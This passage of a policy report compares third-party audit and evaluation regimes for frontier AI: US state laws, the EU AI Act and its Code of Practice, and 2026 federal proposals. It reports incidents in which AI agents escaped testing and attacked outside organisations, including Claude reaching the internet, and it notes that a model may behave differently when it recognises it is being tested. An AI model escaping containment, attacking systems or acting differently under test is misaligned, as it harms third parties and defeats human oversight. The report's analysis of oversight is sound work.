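This is a problem for any voluntary scheme. A cautious lawyer might advise Alder not to commission an audit, because a good report would help it only a little in court and a bad one could be very damaging. Companies with the most to hide would have the most reason to avoid being audited. The original defence would have addressed this by making certification worth the risk, but it would have weakened injured people's claims. Requiring audits, as Illinois does, addresses it without taking away anyone's right to sue.

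### Virginia and Connecticut

WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) lists California as the third state with an independent verification law, after Connecticut and Virginia. The three laws are at very different stages. According to Fathom's announcement, Connecticut authorised a pilot programme for IVOs in May 2026.

Virginia has so far ordered only a study. HB 797, which Governor Abigail Spanberger signed in April 2026 with its Senate counterpart SB 384, directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to evaluate a framework for IVOs. Fathom (2026) reports votes of 84–14 and 40–0. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, the commission is to recommend legislation for licensing AI auditors under a new or existing state agency, and a bill should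 follow in early 2027 if the study goes as intended. Licensing could be stricter than California's registration because the state could refuse a licence to auditors who lack the necessary skills.

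## The European Union: standards, outside evaluators and official inspection

The European Union's AI Act assigns different checks to different kinds of AI. A company that sells an AI system for a sensitive use such as hiring usually assesses the system itself, while some biometric systems and regulated products need approval from an outside body. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can sign a voluntary code that commits them to outside testing. Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has also been able to examine those models and fine developers that break the rules. Unlike Illinois law, the Act does not require frontier developers to hire an auditor every year, although a separate EU law requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms.

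### When a high-risk system needs an outside check

A system can count as high-risk under the Act in two ways. It may have a use listed in Annex III, in areas such as biometrics, education, employment or the administration of justice. Or it may be a product that EU safety law already subjects to outside checks, such as a medical device, or a safety component of such a product.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (the company that puts it on the market) must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, training data, record-keeping and human oversight. The Act calls this conformity assessment. The table shows who carries it out, based on the European Commission's online text of *Article 43* and amendments in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

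| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometrics: identifying people at a distance, sorting them into categories or recognising their emotions | The provider, if it has fully applied the official European standards; otherwise a notified body |
| The other listed uses, such as hiring and education | The provider |
| Products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires. If that law lets manufacturers who follow standards avoid a notified body, they must also follow standards covering all the AI requirements |

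A notified body is an organisation, often a private testing company, that a national authority designates to do these assessments. Notified bodies have long assessed medical devices, including the French breast implants that later led to lawsuits against their certifier.

A provider that assesses itself uses a procedure called internal control, set out in *Annex VI* of the Act (online copy kept by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk). The provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, which in ISO's vocabulary is a first-party check. A notified body examines the same two things from outside and can run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it, so its work can combine an audit with testing.

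Under the EU's rules, a company that sells a program for ranking job applicants can assess the program itself, even if it has followed no published standards. If the company also sells a program that recognises faces in a crowd, a notified body must assess that one unless the company has followed the official standards in full. New York City is stricter about AI hiring tools and requires an outside audit of them.

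The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring and the other listed uses without a new law. It must first consider how well self-assessment protects people and whether there are enough notified bodies.

A provider that needs a notified body can normally choose any of them, which creates the same commercial pressure as in Illinois. The Act makes an exception for biometric systems intended for the police, immigration or asylum authorities, where a public regulator acts as the notified body. The Omnibus added another exception for certain systems that the Commission supervises directly, such as a biometric system that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. In these cases, the Commission assigns the notified body and can dismiss it for poor work. The provider pays the fees but has no say in the choice, which is a sensible compromise.

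### How a standard creates a presumption of compliance

The "official European standards" in these rules are harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, names CEN and CENELEC as the organisations leading this work. The law states the essential requirements, and the standards supply the technical details. The EU has legislated this way since 1985, according to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

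Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, anyone who follows the standard gains a "presumption of conformity". The Future of Life Institute's *Article 40* shows that this presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover" the Act's requirements. The Act requires a high-risk system to be appropriately accurate, for example, and a harmonised standard might specify how to measure errors and what to tell customers about them. A provider that followed it would not have to prove that its method was suitable, and a regulator who disagreed would have to show what was wrong. If the standard did not cover cybersecurity, the provider would still have to prove compliance there in another way.

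A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 does not create this presumption by itself. The Commission would first have to publish the standard's reference for this purpose, and the presumption would then cover only the requirements the standard addresses.

Harmonised standards have more legal weight than the standards in the American laws. A European provider may ignore a harmonised standard, as a developer may under SB 53, but it then loses the presumption of conformity. A provider of biometric systems must also pay for a notified body. If a harmonised standard requires only good procedures, a dangerous system could benefit from the presumption, much as a careless developer can keep its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

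### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

The harmonised standards and the national authorities that designate notified bodies were not ready on time. The European Parliament and Council cited both delays when they postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. The rules for general-purpose models kept their original dates.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of developers of general-purpose models begin |
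| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements begin for the listed high-risk uses (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies that already assess other products to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements begin for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

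The postponement was probably hard to avoid. Without harmonised standards, every provider of a biometric system would have needed a notified body, and few of those bodies could have been ready by then.

Providers can also avoid the new rules by selling early. A high-risk system that is already on the market when the rules begin does not have to comply until its design changes significantly, unless it is intended for public authorities. The exemption covers further copies of the same system. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling it to private employers for years without a conformity assessment, while a competitor that launches in January 2028 would need one. The exemption spares companies from assessing old products, but it gives them a reason to rush new ones out and delay improvements.

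### What the Code of Practice asks of outside evaluators

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many systems. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risks of large-scale harm that come from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has systemic risk. This threshold is a tenth of the one in the American state laws and applies regardless of the developer's revenue.

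Developers can comply by following a Code of Practice. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the chapter on safety and security. The drafters wrote the chapter for only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*. They warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the computing threshold and asked the Commission to keep the rules focused on the most advanced models.

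A developer that signs the chapter commits to writing a framework, much as the American state laws require. The developer must define risk levels and justify its criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. It must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. If the risks are not acceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again.

The Code requires the framework itself to be "state-of-the-art", a minimum that Illinois does not set. Birch, the hypothetical developer in the Illinois example, could get a clean audit report there despite its weak framework. Under the Code, Birch would have broken its commitments by adopting such a framework, even if it followed the framework fully.

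The chapter also requires external testing. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* quotes the commitment that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" will evaluate models in addition to the developer's own staff. According to a Future of Life Institute summary (2025), the evaluators need relevant academic or professional expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality rules.

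The evaluators must also have adequate access, which can include:

- the model's activations, the internal signals it produces as it processes a request;
- its gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would alter its output;
- its logits, the scores it gives to each possible next piece of text;
- its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering;
- the version of the model with the fewest safety measures.

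Access to a version of the model without refusals matters most for measuring dangerous capabilities. The public version may refuse to discuss growing a pathogen. An evaluator who tests only that version learns that the refusals work against the methods tried, but not how much the model could help someone who got past them. Testing a version without those refusals gives a better estimate of that help.

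None of the American state laws guarantees evaluators this kind of access. Under the Code, the full risk assessment also comes before release, which is the right time to test for dangerous capabilities.

### Two ways to release a model without outside testing

According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a signatory does not need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply with the Code. The comparison depends partly on whether the two models perform similarly on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions).

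This exception is reasonable for small updates. If a developer makes a model cheaper to run and its abilities stay the same, a second round of biological testing would probably reveal little and would occupy evaluators whom other developers need. But the developer makes the comparison first, and benchmarks may not detect an important change. Two models could score the same on a set of biology questions even though one is much better at guiding a novice through laboratory work.

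The other exception applies if the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. Alder, the other hypothetical developer, broke its own framework in Illinois because it had promised tests by two laboratories and one was fully booked. The Code does not require two laboratories, so Alder's one outside test could have been enough if it covered the relevant risks. If both laboratories had been full, Alder might still have been able to release the model by showing that it had searched properly for a qualified evaluator.

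Without this exception, a few small laboratories could delay every release in Europe if they were too busy to test the models. But the exception also allows developers to release models that no outsider has tested when evaluators are scarce. A developer could make the shortage worse by offering unattractive terms or starting its search late, so the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, needs to look closely at what counts as a reasonable effort.

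Signatories report their risk assessments and safeguards to the AI Office. They must also publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, according to AI Frontiers. The AI Office therefore receives a fuller account than the public does, whereas the Illinois act does not ensure that a regulator will.

### Who has signed and what other developers must show

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Many of the other signatories are small companies that probably have no model with systemic risk. As of January 2026, Meta and the major Chinese developers had not signed, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

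Developers may choose not to sign, but they must still meet their duties under the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that those who do not sign "need to demonstrate compliance through other means". For a model with systemic risk, this includes showing that they have evaluated it with state-of-the-art methods, tried to make it misbehave and reduced the risks they found.

The AI Act itself does not clearly require outside evaluators. Its preamble mentions "internal or independent external testing" as appropriate. A developer that has not signed the Code could therefore argue that its own staff tested the model well enough. The Commission might disagree, especially if every competitor used outside evaluators, but it would be relying on a general duty instead of an explicit promise. This is the main weakness of the European approach to outside testing, because a company that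 objects to such testing can leave the Code and dispute whether the Act requires it.

Signing the Code does not prove compliance either. In the 2026 amendments, the European Parliament and Council noted that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of conformity. Developers can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but only a harmonised standard would give them that presumption. A future standard for general-purpose models could therefore appeal to developers more than the Code does. If that standard left out external evaluators, developers would have an official way to comply without them.

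### The Commission's power to examine models

The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission had to wait a year after the model rules began before it could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines. A fine can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alder, with $2 billion in revenue, 3% would be $60 million, compared with a maximum of $3 million per violation in Illinois.

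The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to check compliance if the information it has requested is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Office must first consult a board of member state representatives. It does not have to examine every model, and developers do not need its approval before release.

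*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how an evaluation works. The European Commission issues a decision specifying the access it wants and a deadline. It can ask for the model's source code, its weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine the model's behaviour) and the computers that run it. The access may include everything the developer's own employees can see, and the developer must not impose restrictions that materially hinder the evaluation.

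The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation. Otherwise the developer might learn the test questions and adjust the model to pass them. In contrast, the security rules in Illinois mostly protect the developer's secrets from the auditor.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can choose them through an open call, pick them from a standing list, hire them through public procurement or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider:

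- shared ownership, management, staff or resources with a developer;
- contracts with the developer under evaluation, or with any other developer, over at least the previous 12 months;
- earlier appointments by the Commission.

These links do not automatically disqualify anyone, which is useful while qualified evaluators are scarce. The developer can object to an expert, and the Commission can end an expert's appointment for losing independence or failing to protect confidential information.

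The Commission must give a developer at least 21 days to reply to preliminary findings against it before imposing any fine. In urgent cases, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings, and can stop a developer from making a model available if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a violation. Neither SB 53 nor the Illinois act expressly gives officials this power.

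The Omnibus also gave the AI Office strong powers over systems that a developer builds on its own model, such as many chatbots. Its officials can copy records, question staff and enter business premises, but only premises in the EU. The Office can appoint outside experts and auditors to help, and it can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that resists. Several leading developers do most of their research in the United States, so the power to demand access to their models is probably more useful to the Office than the power to enter their premises.

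All of this depends on having enough skilled staff. In 2025 the Code's drafters called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 people implementing the Act in total. They recommended that the Commission copy the UK's AI Security Institute, which pays technical experts more than government normally does and recruits from the leading developers. The Omnibus requires the AI Office to have "adequate resources" but does not specify a number of staff.

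### The first inquiries

In mid-October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the Commission's first known use of its new powers: inquiries into the summer's incidents in which AI agents escaped from tests. In the incident behind California's lawsuit, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

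*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission asked both companies for details of the breaches and asked whether they had affected any EU-based organisations. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. The Commission has therefore not yet used its power to test a model in these cases, although it could do so without opening formal proceedings.

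The Act may not cover the two incidents, because it exempts research and both took place during testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers disputed the Act's scope. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The Code gives that argument some support. Its signatories, among them OpenAI and Anthropic, recognise that they should assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release. But a voluntary code cannot extend the law's scope. If the exemption applies, the Commission could inspect models on the market in great depth but have little authority over an experimental model that causes damage before it reaches the market. Illinois partly addresses this gap by requiring developers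 to report on risks from their internal use of models.

### Yearly audits of large online platforms

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already requires outside audits of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, each must pay an independent firm to audit its compliance with the act at least once a year, and must give the firm access to its data and premises.

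Some of the EU rules cover matters that the Illinois act does not. The audit firm cannot have sold the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell it any for 12 months afterwards. It also cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

The auditor gives an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and must reach it with reasonable assurance, a level that the Illinois act does not specify. If the opinion is not fully positive, the auditor recommends changes. The platform then has a month to explain how it will carry them out, or why it will not. It must also publish the audit report, with redactions for confidential information and security.

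The hardest part of the audit is judging whether a platform has taken the "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures required against systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. An auditor can easily check that a platform has a complaints form, but deciding whether its recommendation algorithm does enough to protect teenagers is more like the judgment of reasonable care that SB 1047 would have required of auditors. If auditors cannot examine something or form an opinion on it, they must explain why in the report, and such a gap does not mean the platform passed.

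These audits now also matter for AI systems built into large platforms. The European Parliament and Council describe the platform's risk assessment, safeguards and yearly audit as the "first point of entry" for assessing such a system. This avoids two inquiries into the same chatbot, though the AI Office can still investigate later. But the Omnibus's preamble states that officials may use information obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. So although the AI Office can read the published audit, the platform could probably stop it from using the unpublished evidence behind a bad result.

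## US proposals of 2026 to require independent testing of models

The European Commission can test a powerful model itself, but none of the US laws described so far requires a developer to let outsiders run experiments on one. In 2026, three federal proposals moved towards such a requirement. Anthropic published a policy framework in June, two members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and in October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. The framework and the FRONTIER Act would both have outsiders assess developers regularly, but neither would require an assessment to be finished before a model is released.

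### How a testing mandate works

Suppose a law required Alder, the hypothetical developer from the Illinois example, to have its next model tested. The law would have to settle five things:

1. **Coverage.** Nobody knows what a new model can do until someone tests it, so the law needs a threshold that Alder can check beforehand, such as computing power or spending.
2. **Risks.** "Dangerous" is too vague to test. "Helps a novice grow a pathogen" can become an experiment.
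3. **The tester and the timing.** A government laboratory, a licensed firm or any willing outsider could run the tests. Tests before release can prevent harm, while later tests can only limit it.
4. **Failure.** The law can set a limit in advance, or leave the tester to judge whether a result is too risky.
5. **The consequence.** An official might order Alder to hold the model back, or might first have to persuade a court.

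Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a strict version in 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the act would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market. The 2026 proposals rely mainly on private evaluators.

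| | Anthropic's framework (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's draft bill (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate | "Qualified" evaluators; a licence is one option | Organisations with a federal licence, for the largest developers | Evaluators who register and certify themselves |
| Grounds for stopping a model | A missing, poor or unfavourable evaluation | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk |
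| Who decides | An agency or a court | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review later | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Status | Policy proposal | Referred to two House committees | Not introduced; Anthropic has promised changes |

### Anthropic's June framework

In an essay that June, Dario Amodei compared frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs. He proposed AI regulation based on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with mandatory testing by a qualified third party and the power to block or reverse the release of models that fall short. This was a change for Anthropic. In 2024, the company expected testing to become a legal requirement eventually but thought it was "not obvious" what would work at the time, according to a passage quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

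The framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. It applies only to those that also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory that has sold very little so far, whereas most of the duties in the state laws do not apply to such a company.

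The framework lists four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research and development. The last is included because a model that can do research by itself could bring on the other three sooner or make them worse.

Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to "regularly engage" at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would examine the models and safeguards and question the company. It would then publish a review of the company's latest risk report, a document due at least every six months. The review would cover the report's rigour, whether its redactions were appropriate, and whether the evaluator agreed with the company about the level of each risk.

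In Illinois, the hypothetical developer Birch got a clean audit after its employees held an afternoon's discussion. Anthropic's framework improves on a compliance audit because an evaluator could write that such a discussion is no evidence that a model is safe.

The framework is less specific about the tests. It does not list the experiments an evaluator must run, define what result counts as failure, or require the evaluator to finish before release.

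It is also deliberately undecided about enforcement. One option would let a government agency act on four kinds of violation:

- a required report or evaluation is missing;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the outcome;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

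The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the violation or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent overreach, the framework suggests that the agency might be barred from acting on its own assessment of the risk. It could then do nothing about a model that government scientists thought dangerous if a properly conducted evaluation had not shown it to be.

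That would make the choice of evaluator very important. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may look for the evaluator who will "ask the least of them" and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. It also wants the government to build its own capacity to evaluate models, which could eventually replace private evaluators.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four co-sponsors from both parties. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the bill was referred that day to the committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology. The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft they had released in June.

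The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report on each release. A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire an auditor each year. The audit would closely follow the one in Illinois and check only whether the company complies with its own framework.

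A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also retain a federally licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether its framework and safeguards are adequate. Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each had $6 billion in revenue over three years, but Alder spent $12 billion on AI and Birch spent $9 billion. Alder would need an IVO, while Birch would need only the compliance audit, even if its framework were weaker. Federal minimum requirements for frameworks would help, but Birch's auditor would not have to judge whether its framework met them.

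The bill does not require an IVO to run experiments on a model. Applicants for a licence must propose the benchmarks and methods they would use, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for assessments. IVOs can demand access to the developer's staff, systems and records, so they could run tests, and the Under Secretary could probably require them to.

An IVO would report at least every six months. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the findings first. Officials could also read the unredacted report, which Illinois does not guarantee. But Alder could receive a good report in January and release a much stronger model in March, before the IVO had assessed it. Two rules could apply after such a change, but neither would make Alder delay the release. The Under Secretary could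 order an extra assessment, and the IVO would have seven days to report if it determined that its January conclusion no longer held.

The bill's oddest feature is its standard for passing, which accepts safeguards if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $1 billion in benefits, and its worst plausible misuse would cause $10 billion in damage. On a simple calculation, the model passes if the chance of that misuse is below 10%, so a 9% chance of a $10 billion disaster would be acceptable. An IVO could weigh the risk more cautiously, but the bill does not require it to. Nobody can currently measure such a probability well enough to tell 9% from 11%.

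OpenAI supports parts of the bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, announced this in September at a meeting with lawmakers. It was the first time OpenAI had supported a federal requirement for third-party assessment.

The main dispute is over state law. The bill would stop states from imposing their own requirements on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Jay Obernolte's office presents this as a way to avoid "a patchwork of state regulations". The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the laws the clause is aimed at. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June discussion draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought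 its "sweeping preemption" of state laws would make it do more harm than good.

The FRONTIER Act's timing makes this worse, because its ban on state rules would take effect immediately, while developers would have a year to publish a federal framework. California could therefore lose the power to enforce SB 53's framework rules up to a year before anything replaced them. The duty to retain an IVO would begin a year after the government licensed the first IVO with capacity for a client. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed federal framework in June, warned against displacing state laws before the federal replacement exists. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal one begins.

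### Anthropic's October draft bill

The draft that Politico published on 16 October has weaker rules for evaluators than the FRONTIER Act. The draft requires outside evaluators to assess companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and that developers could pay them as long as payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

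Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that under Anthropic's October draft bill, evaluators could certify themselves and the Commerce Department might never set standards for them. The draft would also displace state laws on third-party evaluation. Illinois requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", which the draft could replace with self-certification. In June, Anthropic opposed overriding state laws unless Congress enacted a federal regime at least as strong as the best measures in Anthropic's framework, which included standards for evaluators. The October draft does not meet that condition.

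Hashim also says the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act because it has good provisions on company security and addresses models that escape containment and the risks of automated AI research.

Anthropic partly accepted the criticism. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted to see in law, and promised to make clearer that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his statement with objections, including that lawmakers may treat a circulated draft as the company's opening offer. On 7 December, Amodei said he had not read the text and that his staff had gone beyond their task, according to *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (EconoTimes, 2026).

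### Who may stop a model, and how quickly

The US government has already forced models off the market without a testing law. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic then blocked all users from accessing them. The administration gave no public explanation, according to the Cato Institute. A formal power to block models would therefore also limit what officials can do.

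The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce order a model withdrawn. Suppose an IVO decides on 1 June that Alder's model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The IVO must refer the matter to the Secretary by 4 June. On 5 June the Secretary issues a provisional order to withdraw the model. The Secretary can do this without warning Alder first if the danger leaves no time. Alder has ten days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order. The order lapses by 20 July unless the Secretary has made it final, which requires a written finding. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after a new finding.

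The Secretary can also act without a referral, and an order can cover training and internal use as well as release. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully breaks an order can go to prison. These powers are much stronger than any in state law. However, courts could hear only constitutional claims against the order until it became final, so Alder could lose up to 45 days of sales based on an official's preliminary judgement.

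Anthropic's October draft would require the Commerce Department to prove its case to a federal judge before blocking a model. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The danger would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

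Cimino defended the use of courts because the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, though he agreed that the standard of proof must not be so high that nobody uses the power. Mowshowitz replied that some AI accidents may be impossible to undo, so the government should withdraw the model first and argue afterwards. The June export controls give each of them some support, because they show that an administration can act fast and that it may do so without giving reasons.

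A short emergency order would meet most of both concerns if it expired unless a judge confirmed it. Anthropic's June framework lists this option, so its absence from the reported October terms is disappointing.

The two bills would also limit other ways of blocking a model. The FRONTIER Act would make its procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A future administration might still impose export controls and cite a different reason. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic's draft would bar other agencies from suspending a model, while Cimino maintains that it would not affect export controls or national security powers. Any revised text should specify which powers other agencies would keep.

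### Evaluators who work inside the company

On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to slow improvements in AI capabilities. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside frontier companies to verify the slowdown. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that evaluators at Anthropic would get access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings.

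An evaluator working on site could see things that an annual auditor would miss. OpenAI missed or ignored warning signs before its agents attacked Hugging Face, according to California's lawsuit. An evaluator who read the same monitoring reports as OpenAI's staff might have noticed those signs.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks Amodei's idea is "extremely naive". He fears that evaluators who have a desk at an AI company and go to its staff drinks on Fridays will come to see its employees as friends and find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

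But Chiodo argues that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. Evaluators who are kept away from staff might stay impartial but learn very little. Rotating evaluators regularly would probably help them stay impartial, as would a ban on taking a job at the company soon afterwards, which Anthropic's June framework suggests. Chiodo adds that an audit team needs an expert to match each role in the development team, so one or two resident evaluators would not be enough.

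The second worry is that Anthropic would keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from what evaluators publish. Chiodo thinks that reserving this right in a first proposal means "you've already lost the game". Amodei answers that Anthropic could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. That is a good rule, but Anthropic would apply it to itself, and an embarrassing finding about a model will often contain proprietary details. The FRONTIER Act has a better solution for its IVO reports, because officials who think a redaction goes too far can ask the Under Secretary to review it against the original.

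Amodei's offer is also voluntary, so a company could end it when relations became difficult. California's proposed ASSURE Act would require AI companies to have auditors inside them. That requirement could stop a company from removing its evaluators, but it would not make them less friendly with the staff. At the federal level, Cimino said in October that the ideas in Amodei's essay were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether they could become legislation.

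### The White House accord

The first outside auditors to arrive under a national arrangement will probably come from a voluntary agreement. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House in September that contained four commitments and no dates. On 3 December the White House published deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

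| By | Each company is to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | engage an outside auditor, set up its own safety monitoring team, and say when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | adopt minimum standards for those controls and, if possible, have independent board members check its compliance |

The accord is a year ahead of Illinois, where the audit requirement starts in 2028, but it carries no legal penalty and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 30 December for work that starts the following summer.

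The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because an audit needs criteria to check against and the companies' minimum standards for safety controls are due a month after they hire their auditors. If an auditor spent January helping to write those standards, it would then be checking its own work, which California's AB 1405 will prohibit for registered auditors from 2029.

The accord could still be useful. It will give six large companies practice with outside auditors and show which firms are willing to do the work. A company could also make its promise binding by writing it into the framework it publishes under SB 53.

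### What aviation and drug regulators can measure

Amodei's comparison with airplanes and drugs is fair about the stakes, but those regulators have measurements that AI testers lack.

Before a new type of airliner can carry passengers, the FAA must certify its design. The wing must withstand, for at least three seconds, one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. The manufacturer must also show that any catastrophic system failure is extremely improbable, which engineers usually take to mean about one in a billion flight hours. A billion hours of test flights would be impractical, so engineers estimate the probability by combining the known failure rates of individual parts with an analysis of how those parts depend on each other.

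Drug regulators rely mostly on trials that compare patients who took a set dose with similar patients who did not. The trials also put limits on what the regulator may have missed. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate among similar patients is probably below 1 in 1,000. (The usual rule is to divide three by the number of patients, which gives a limit with 95% confidence.)

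Suppose a tester sends Alder's model 3,000 requests for help with a biological weapon, and it refuses them all. The same calculation gives a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, but only for requests like the ones in the test. Someone determined to misuse the model will look for a request that nobody tried, whereas patients do not search for a dose that will hurt them. That person can also make thousands of attempts and may share whatever works.

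AI testers also have no equivalent of the engineers' failure rates, because no AI model is known to have caused a catastrophe on the scale these bills describe. The Center for Democracy and Technology adds that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse a system in different settings, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. The Institute for Security and Technology found that measures do not yet exist for loss of control or for AI that improves itself, which correspond closely to two of the four risks in Anthropic's framework. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

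AI testers can still usefully measure whether a model completes a particular hacking task, whether novices do better at laboratory work with its help, and whether skilled attackers get past its safeguards within a week. Such tests can show that a model is dangerous much more easily than that it is safe. This is a reason to let officials block a model when a test reveals a serious danger, and to be wary of any certificate of a model's safety.

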